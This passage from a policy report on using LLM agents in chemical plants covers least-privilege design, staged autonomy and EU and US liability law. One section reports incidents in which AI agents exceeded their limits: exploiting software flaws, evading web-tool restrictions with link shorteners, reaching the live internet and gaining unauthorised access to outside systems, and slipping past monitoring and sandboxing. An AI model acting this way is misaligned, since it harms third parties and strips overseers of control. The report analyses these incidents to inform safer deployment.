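| Structural | An error spreads through connected agents and tools | A maintenance agent wrongly reports that the cooling is repaired, and a scheduling agent raises the feed |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Three agents share a login, so the log doesn't show which one changed the setpoint |

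The guide's central rule is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, for only as long as necessary. An agent that reduces by-product could read the temperature and the product analysis, and change one setpoint within one range. Its key would expire after each change, and the software would check its permission at every command. It could not edit the logs or extend its own permissions. The plant's engineers, not the agent, would decide which actions need human approval.

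The agencies also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, and redundant agents to check one another's outputs. These recommendations look weaker given the poor results of the model that acted as judge in *OperAItor*. A plant should use such agents in addition to its fixed checker, not as a replacement for it.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They write that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

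### Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

Events at two AI companies later that year supported this caution. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

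In one case, a model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

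Anthropic considers its earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests much more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In all these tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases.

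The OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI had also assumed that its monitoring would detect any successful attempt to reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October.

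Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the training pause was the company's second in three months. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had also gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. They found developer keys for the Department of Education's data, and in another case took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The agents don't appear to have disclosed any non-public information.

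### What the incidents show about plants

None of these incidents took place in a plant or involved an agent moving a machine. The share of 9 in 43 comes from a hacking exercise with safeguards switched off, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that such tests favour persistence and working around obstacles. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and selected only 9.2 million for closer review. It found no further case as severe as the first four. Neither the exercise nor the search measures how often an agent with a few fixed tools would exceed its limits on a reactor.

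Anthropic says that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to complete the task. In a plant, the obstacle could be a stuck valve or a forbidden setpoint like those Joo and Kim's agents requested. An agent should therefore have a permitted way to give up, such as a tool that reports the task as impossible and calls the operator.

The incidents also show that a documented boundary may not actually exist. Anthropic's models were told in their instructions that they had no internet connection, but they had one. A plant's operators could be just as wrong about their control network if a contractor once installed a remote connection and nobody recorded it. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Plant operators could do the same by using the agent's computer and login to try to reach every controller that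 the agent should not be able to access. They should do this before connecting the agent and again after any change to the network.

Before the incidents, Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Adding a layer helps most if the layers don't share a weakness. Suppose a network filter and a plan checker each fail to stop a dangerous command with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and a shared mistake disables both with probability c. The command gets through with probability

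P = c + (1 − c) q₁q₂.

If two layers each fail once in 100 times and share no weakness, the command gets through both once in 10,000 times. If there is a 1 in 200 chance that both rely on the same outdated drawing, the command gets through about once in 200 times, or fifty times as often. OpenAI had several layers, and its alarm worked, but the network filter and the automatic stop both failed.

Anthropic has since built software that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also set its computing clusters to refuse all outgoing traffic by default. A plant can do the same by blocking every connection except those an agent needs. But whenever the plant ends an agent's task, it also has to start the fallback routine.

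There is much less public evidence from industry. Both official guides illustrate their warnings with invented cases instead of incidents from plants. A company whose agent spoils a batch may never disclose it, so a lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that agents in plants stay within their limits.

### Where the advice conflicts with the programmes

The agencies want agents kept to low-risk tasks and a person involved when AI controls equipment. But China's industry ministry wants machine tools that decide and act in a closed loop, and the European Commission's call for self-running laboratories allows full autonomy. The US National Science Foundation is funding laboratories that scientists can program remotely, which requires inbound connections of the kind the principles discourage for control networks. American and British agencies helped write both guides, so both governments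 are funding faster progress while some of their own agencies urge caution.

The Commission's call for agents conflicts with the advice in less obvious ways. It seeks agents that coordinate without a central controller, while ASD's ACSC recommends a central service that checks permission for every request. These aims are compatible if the agents can divide work among themselves but can't grant one another access. The call also encourages agents with long-term memory. An agent that stored the technician's note as a lesson could repeat the mistake for months, so operators need to be able to inspect and erase what agents remember.

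The May 2026 guide's idea of graduated autonomy is the best basis for a compromise. An agent starts with little access, gets more as evidence accumulates, and loses access if it performs badly. The reactor's agent could go through four stages.

| Stage | What the agent can reach | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A digital twin only | About 3,000 varied faults without a dangerous command |
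| Advice | Data copied out of the control network | Months of advice that engineers have compared with the plant's results |
| Action after approval | One setpoint, from 78 to 82 °C | Operators reject nearly all the wrong proposals in a simulator test, and a network test finds no other route to the controllers |
| Action alone | The same setpoint and range | None, but the agent returns to an earlier stage after a model update or if the reactor passes 100 °C more often |

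From the third stage on, a one-way link no longer works, because commands have to reach the plant. The plant could install a gateway that accepts one named setpoint within one range and rejects everything else. CISA accepts brokered connections of this general kind as long as the AI has no permanent access. The gateway is still an opening, so the plant gives up some protection to use the agent. Anthropic is previewing the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. If the standard includes limits on what an agent may change, plants could set those limits in the same way for agents from different suppliers.

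Whether the fourth stage is still low-risk depends on the process. The agencies suggest judging an action by its impact, its likelihood and how easily it can be reversed. If the product is equally good anywhere between 78 and 82 °C, a wrong choice within that range does little harm and the operator can undo it. Cutting an expensive casting with a machine tool is not low-risk by these criteria, so a person or a fixed program should check the cutting path first.

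Governments could tie funding to these stages, paying for full autonomy in simulators now and for live equipment only after an agent has passed the earlier stages. The UK could start with its £100 million fund for tests in "live operational environments". China could meet its target of 1,000 agents by 2027 with agents that only advise, because the ministry has not said how much authority the agents need.

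The compromise doesn't cover emergencies that develop too fast for a person to approve each step. An agent acting alone would save the most time in these emergencies, but they also call for the safety decisions that the agencies want to keep away from LLMs. For the stuck cooling valve, following the agencies' advice means relying on the fixed fallback routine and the trip, while the agent only tells the operator what has probably gone wrong.

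## Who answers when an agent causes harm

Suppose the plant does use its agent when the cooling valve on the example reactor sticks. The valve is 10% open, but the digital twin shows it as 30% open. The agent proposes cutting the feed to 60% and sending a technician to free the valve by hand. The twin predicts that the tank will peak at 95 °C. The plan checker passes the plan and the control-room operator approves it. The tank reaches 106 °C, still below the trip at 110 °C, and the water trapped in the cooling jacket starts to boil. When the technician loosens the valve, steam escapes and scalds both their hands.

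### The chain from the model to the technician

Five parties had a part in this, and each would need different records to show what it did.

| Party | What it may have done wrong | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Changed the model without notice, or kept quiet about a known weakness | Version history, test results, notices to customers |
| Integrator, which built the agent, twin and checker | Never tested a valve stuck almost closed | Test cases, twin settings, checker rules, instructions for use |
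| Plant company | Put off repairing a flow sensor, or gave one operator too many proposals | Maintenance records, hazard analysis, proposals per hour |
| Control-room operator | Approved the plan without checking the flow of cooling water | What the screen showed, and for how long |
| Public funder | Paid for a live trial without asking for earlier results | Grant conditions, progress and incident reports |

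Investigators also need the exact prompt, the model's output and the model version. They can't rely on running the agent again, because an LLM may answer differently the second time and the supplier may have withdrawn that version. All the records have to use the same clock. If the approval software's clock is two minutes slow, the log may show that the operator approved the plan before the flow alarm sounded, when the alarm came first.

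The operator who approved an agent's action is the easiest person to blame for the harm it causes, because the approval record shows their name and the time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to a system takes the blame for it despite having barely controlled it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If the record also showed that an operator had 40 of an agent's proposals to check that hour, some of the blame would move to whoever planned the shift.

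It can also be unclear who is responsible within a large model provider. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, providers should assign responsibility for managing systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A scald to one technician is not a systemic risk, but records of who held these roles could still show who decided to release the model.

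The Commission will probably pay nothing if an agent it funded causes harm, because under the standard Horizon Europe grant agreement it accepts no liability for damage that a project causes to third parties. It does answer to Parliament and the auditors, who can ask what conditions it attached to the money. They would find few conditions to enforce in the call for agent projects, since applicants chose their own validation methods.

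### When the AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. An agent can count as high-risk because of the infrastructure it helps run or the product it is part of.

The infrastructure list covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent there is high-risk only if its provider intends it as a safety component, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls a "narrow gateway". The AI Act Service Desk's official guide, *Critical Infrastructure*, classes software as high-risk if it looks for anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown, but not if it warns the control centre of a coming outage, because that software is one precaution among several. The guide also excludes systems that forecast grid imbalances, even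 though their errors could affect the stability of the grid. The distinction between anomaly reports and warnings looks thin, since a tired operator may well treat them the same way.

Chemical plants aren't on this list, so the reactor's agent would have to qualify through product law. The agent must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. A pressurised reactor can meet the assessment condition, because EU law requires outside assessment of all but the least hazardous pressure equipment.

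Whether the agent is a safety component is harder to settle. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimisation or convenience. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example similar to the reactor case, an AI system meant to predict runaway pressure and trigger a shutdown. That system is a safety component because of its purpose. The draft also discusses software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Although efficiency isn't a safety function, the software is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire.

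An agent that handles faults can endanger people below 110 °C, the temperature at which a separate system trips the reactor. The scald happened at 106 °C, so the trip protected the tank but not a technician working on the cooling line. Under that reasoning, the separate trip may not be enough to exempt an agent that only reduces by-product. The integrator may still argue that its agent supervises the plant and isn't part of the pressure vessel. Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities, and they save money if they conclude that an agent isn't covered.

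The draft does close some loopholes. The European Commission writes that if a provider advertises a general-purpose system for almost any use, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't be enough to avoid the high-risk classification. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers connected agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. Otherwise an integrator could avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk job among several agents that each look harmless.

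The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. The amending law later moved machinery to a different part of the Act, so some of the draft's passages on machinery are already out of date. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

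### Dates after the 2026 changes

The amending law also postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The table shows the old and new dates, taken from a comparison by the law firm Cooley, along with the dates for the other relevant laws.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | In force |
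| New Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk rules for critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | None | By 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same type and model. An integrator that sells its first reactor agent in July 2028 could therefore keep selling it without meeting those rules. How long the exemption lasts depends on whether replacing the agent's language model counts as a significant change. It should, because earlier test results no longer apply to the agent, but the amending law doesn't settle the point.

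### Duties, logs and incident reports

If the high-risk rules apply to the reactor's agent, the integrator is normally the provider and the plant company the deployer. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, document the design, test accuracy and robustness, make human oversight possible under Article 14, and complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the agent, monitor its performance and stop using it if it seems dangerous. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using the agent, so the technician should have been told that an agent might be planning the repair.

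These roles can change. If the plant company buys a general office agent and connects it to the reactor for a high-risk purpose, the company becomes the provider. Under the 2026 amendments, which take effect with the high-risk rules, the original provider must then give the company documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably say so. A separate clause requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the supplier of the model inside it. The European Union made breaches of either clause punishable by fines.

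The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. It describes the purpose of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation, but doesn't list what an agent's log should contain. An integrator could therefore record the approved plan and leave out the four that the checker rejected. The six-month minimum is also short for a plant, where a worker who breathes in a solvent after a badly planned repair may not fall ill for years.

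The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after it learns of the incident, ten days if somebody died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious harm to health, property or the environment also counts as a serious incident. A deployer that discovers the incident must immediately tell the provider, then the authority. Until the provider has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation, so the provider of an agent on a cloud service has to stop its usual updates.

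Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to send some of these reports to the Commission's AI Office instead, because it supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. The European Union excluded critical infrastructure and regulated products from this arrangement, so reports about most industrial agents will go to national authorities. Those authorities will need to share information to spot the same fault in plants in different countries.

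Until the high-risk rules apply, the scald will appear only in ordinary accident records. Employers in the EU must list accidents that keep a worker off work for more than three working days. Authorities report major chemical accidents to the Commission, but injuries inside a plant meet the threshold only if at least one person dies or at least six are hospitalised for a day or more. Neither system requires anyone to record that an AI agent planned the work.

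### The research exemption and the planned investigations

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A self-running laboratory funded by the EU's RAISE call may therefore fall outside the Act, which makes the undefined conditions in the call more important. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. This exemption covers an integrator testing its agent on a digital twin, but not on the live reactor.

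The amending law lets providers of high-risk AI for products such as pressure equipment test it in real conditions under an agreed plan, and member states may allow the same for machinery. The provider remains liable for any damage during the test.

The Commission may soon have to decide how far the exemption reaches. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. The news site Bot Mutiny, summarising the Euronews report in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), wrote that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

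On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

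*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The companies can argue that the agents escaped during internal tests, which the Act exempts. The exemption doesn't cover real-world tests, but this may not help the Commission, because the Act defines these as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose. However, both companies also sell general-purpose models in the EU, and providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce systemic risks. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure of that risk assessment. This seems the better argument, since it concerns a duty the companies already have and doesn't require the escape to be a regulated test.

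An integrator could make a similar mistake if it thinks it is testing an agent on a digital twin but the agent is connected to the real PLC. If the exemption covers accidental escapes, the high-risk rules would not apply to such a test, though an injured technician could still sue for negligence.

### Machinery from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. In the reactor example, it would cover equipment such as the stirrer, but it matters more for the robots and machine tools that governments want agents to run.

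Machines designed to work with varying levels of autonomy must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions. This data must be kept for a year, twice the minimum in the AI Act, and a log of safety software versions must be kept for five years. After an accident with a robot, investigators could therefore find out which version was running, which they may not be able to do for an office agent.

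An outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Whether this includes a frozen model is open to argument. Anyone who modifies a machine in a way its maker didn't foresee, and thereby creates a new hazard that needs extra protection, takes on the manufacturer's duties. A factory that adds an agent to an old milling machine could take on these duties.

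Originally, AI in machinery would have had to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules as well as the machinery rules. The European Union ended most of this overlap in July 2026, so machinery will have its own version of the AI requirements. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection "is not dropped, it is relocated", which is largely right for manufacturers. The paper lists the requirements the Commission has to carry over, which are the technical requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The list does not include the deployer's duties, so a factory that uses the machine will have to rely on workplace safety law to learn who should supervise the agent and when to switch it off.

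### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation set duties and penalties, but they don't provide compensation for the technician. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance pays for treatment and lost earnings. In return, an injured worker can normally sue the employer or a colleague only if they acted intentionally. The technician can still sue whoever made the agent.

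The new Product Liability Directive makes that easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The maker of a defective product is liable even if it took all reasonable care. Software now clearly counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The integrator would be liable as the manufacturer, and if the defect was in the model, the model provider would also be liable as the maker of a component. The technician could then claim the full amount from either company, and no contract between them could limit that claim. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but an integrator that sells an agent built on it is not.

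A defective product is one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account how the product may behave if it goes on learning. The technician has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which would be close to impossible without the companies' records. The directive helps in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If they refuse, it presumes that the agent was defective.
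- The court presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the technician only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

Defendants can rebut each presumption. A missing log would therefore hurt the integrator more than the technician. This gives integrators a better reason to keep full records than the AI Act's six-month minimum does.

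Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from an update they controlled, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If the integrator learned in March that its twin misjudged stuck valves and the accident happened in June, the integrator can't use this defence. A substantial modification can also bring an older product under the new rules.

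Makers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may exclude this defence. The defence should rarely succeed for an LLM agent, because it is well known in the field that these models give wrong answers, even if a particular wrong answer may have been impossible to foresee.

An agent that only advises raises a different problem, because information isn't a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A supplier could argue that its agent's suggestion is information too. The technician would reply that the agent is software, which is a product,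 and that it was defective. That argument is stronger when the agent sends commands itself.

The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not damage to property used only for business. Compensation for a ruined batch or a damaged reactor therefore depends on the contract, and software suppliers often cap what they will pay. A plant company should check that cap before it looks at the software's accuracy figures.

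### The withdrawn proposal and US law

In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, such as a negligence claim against the plant company. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, if a company had breached a relevant duty, presume that the breach caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The withdrawal makes little difference to the technician's claim against the integrator, because the new product rules offer similar help. But negligence law still differs across the 27 member states, and people depend on it if the product rules don't cover their loss or if their claim is against a company that only used the agent.

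In the United States, state law governs most of this liability. Workers' compensation normally prevents an injured worker from suing the employer but not the maker of the equipment, much as in Germany. Makers can be liable without fault for defective products, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead. Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

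Federal workplace rules require an employer to report a death within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24. Plants with certain dangerous chemicals must also begin investigating a serious incident or near miss within 48 hours and keep the report for five years. These deadlines are much shorter than the AI Act's, but the rules don't require any information about AI.

### The responsibility gap

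The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible for what they can control and foresee, and that nobody can fully control or foresee what such a machine will do. In the reactor case, the model provider never saw the plant, the integrator tested hundreds of other faults, the company followed the instructions, and the operator approved a plan that the checker had passed. If they all acted reasonably, a negligence claim against any of them fails, even though the agent's plan injured someone.

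Product liability doesn't close this gap completely. A court may decide that an agent which fails once in 10,000 faults is not defective because it is as safe as anyone could expect. Companies also bear their own losses. Criminal law is even harder to apply because it usually requires a guilty person. In Germany, companies can receive administrative fines but can't be criminally prosecuted, so prosecutors would investigate individuals, probably starting with the operator.

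Sceptics such as Daniel Tigard, who published *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* in 2021, reply that our ordinary practices of holding people responsible can cope. Nobody chose the harmful plan, but several people chose to connect an agent that would sometimes produce one. If one in 100,000 of the reactor agent's 52,560 decisions a year is dangerous, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵²⁵⁶⁰ ≈ 41%.

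A company that knows this figure can't call the accident unforeseeable, even if it couldn't have predicted which valve would be involved or on what day. When boilers, medicines or employees cause harm, courts have long asked whether the company chose, tested and supervised them properly, or held it liable regardless of fault. Neither approach requires that anyone intended the particular harm.

In Europe, the sceptics have the better case on the technician's compensation. Accident insurance pays regardless of who was at fault, and the new directive removes the need to show that the manufacturer was at fault. The gap is more serious for blame, because many small, defensible decisions can add up to a dangerous system without any one of them being negligent. The lack of records makes the gap look larger than it is, since a missing test report can make it impossible to tell who made a bad decision.

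Manufacturers of medicines avoid part of this problem because a named person certifies each batch before sale. A plant could likewise have a named manager sign a statement of how many dangerous decisions a year the company accepts and what evidence supports the estimate, both before the agent starts and after every model update. The signature alone wouldn't make the agent safer, but somebody senior would have to look at the 41% figure before the technician started work.
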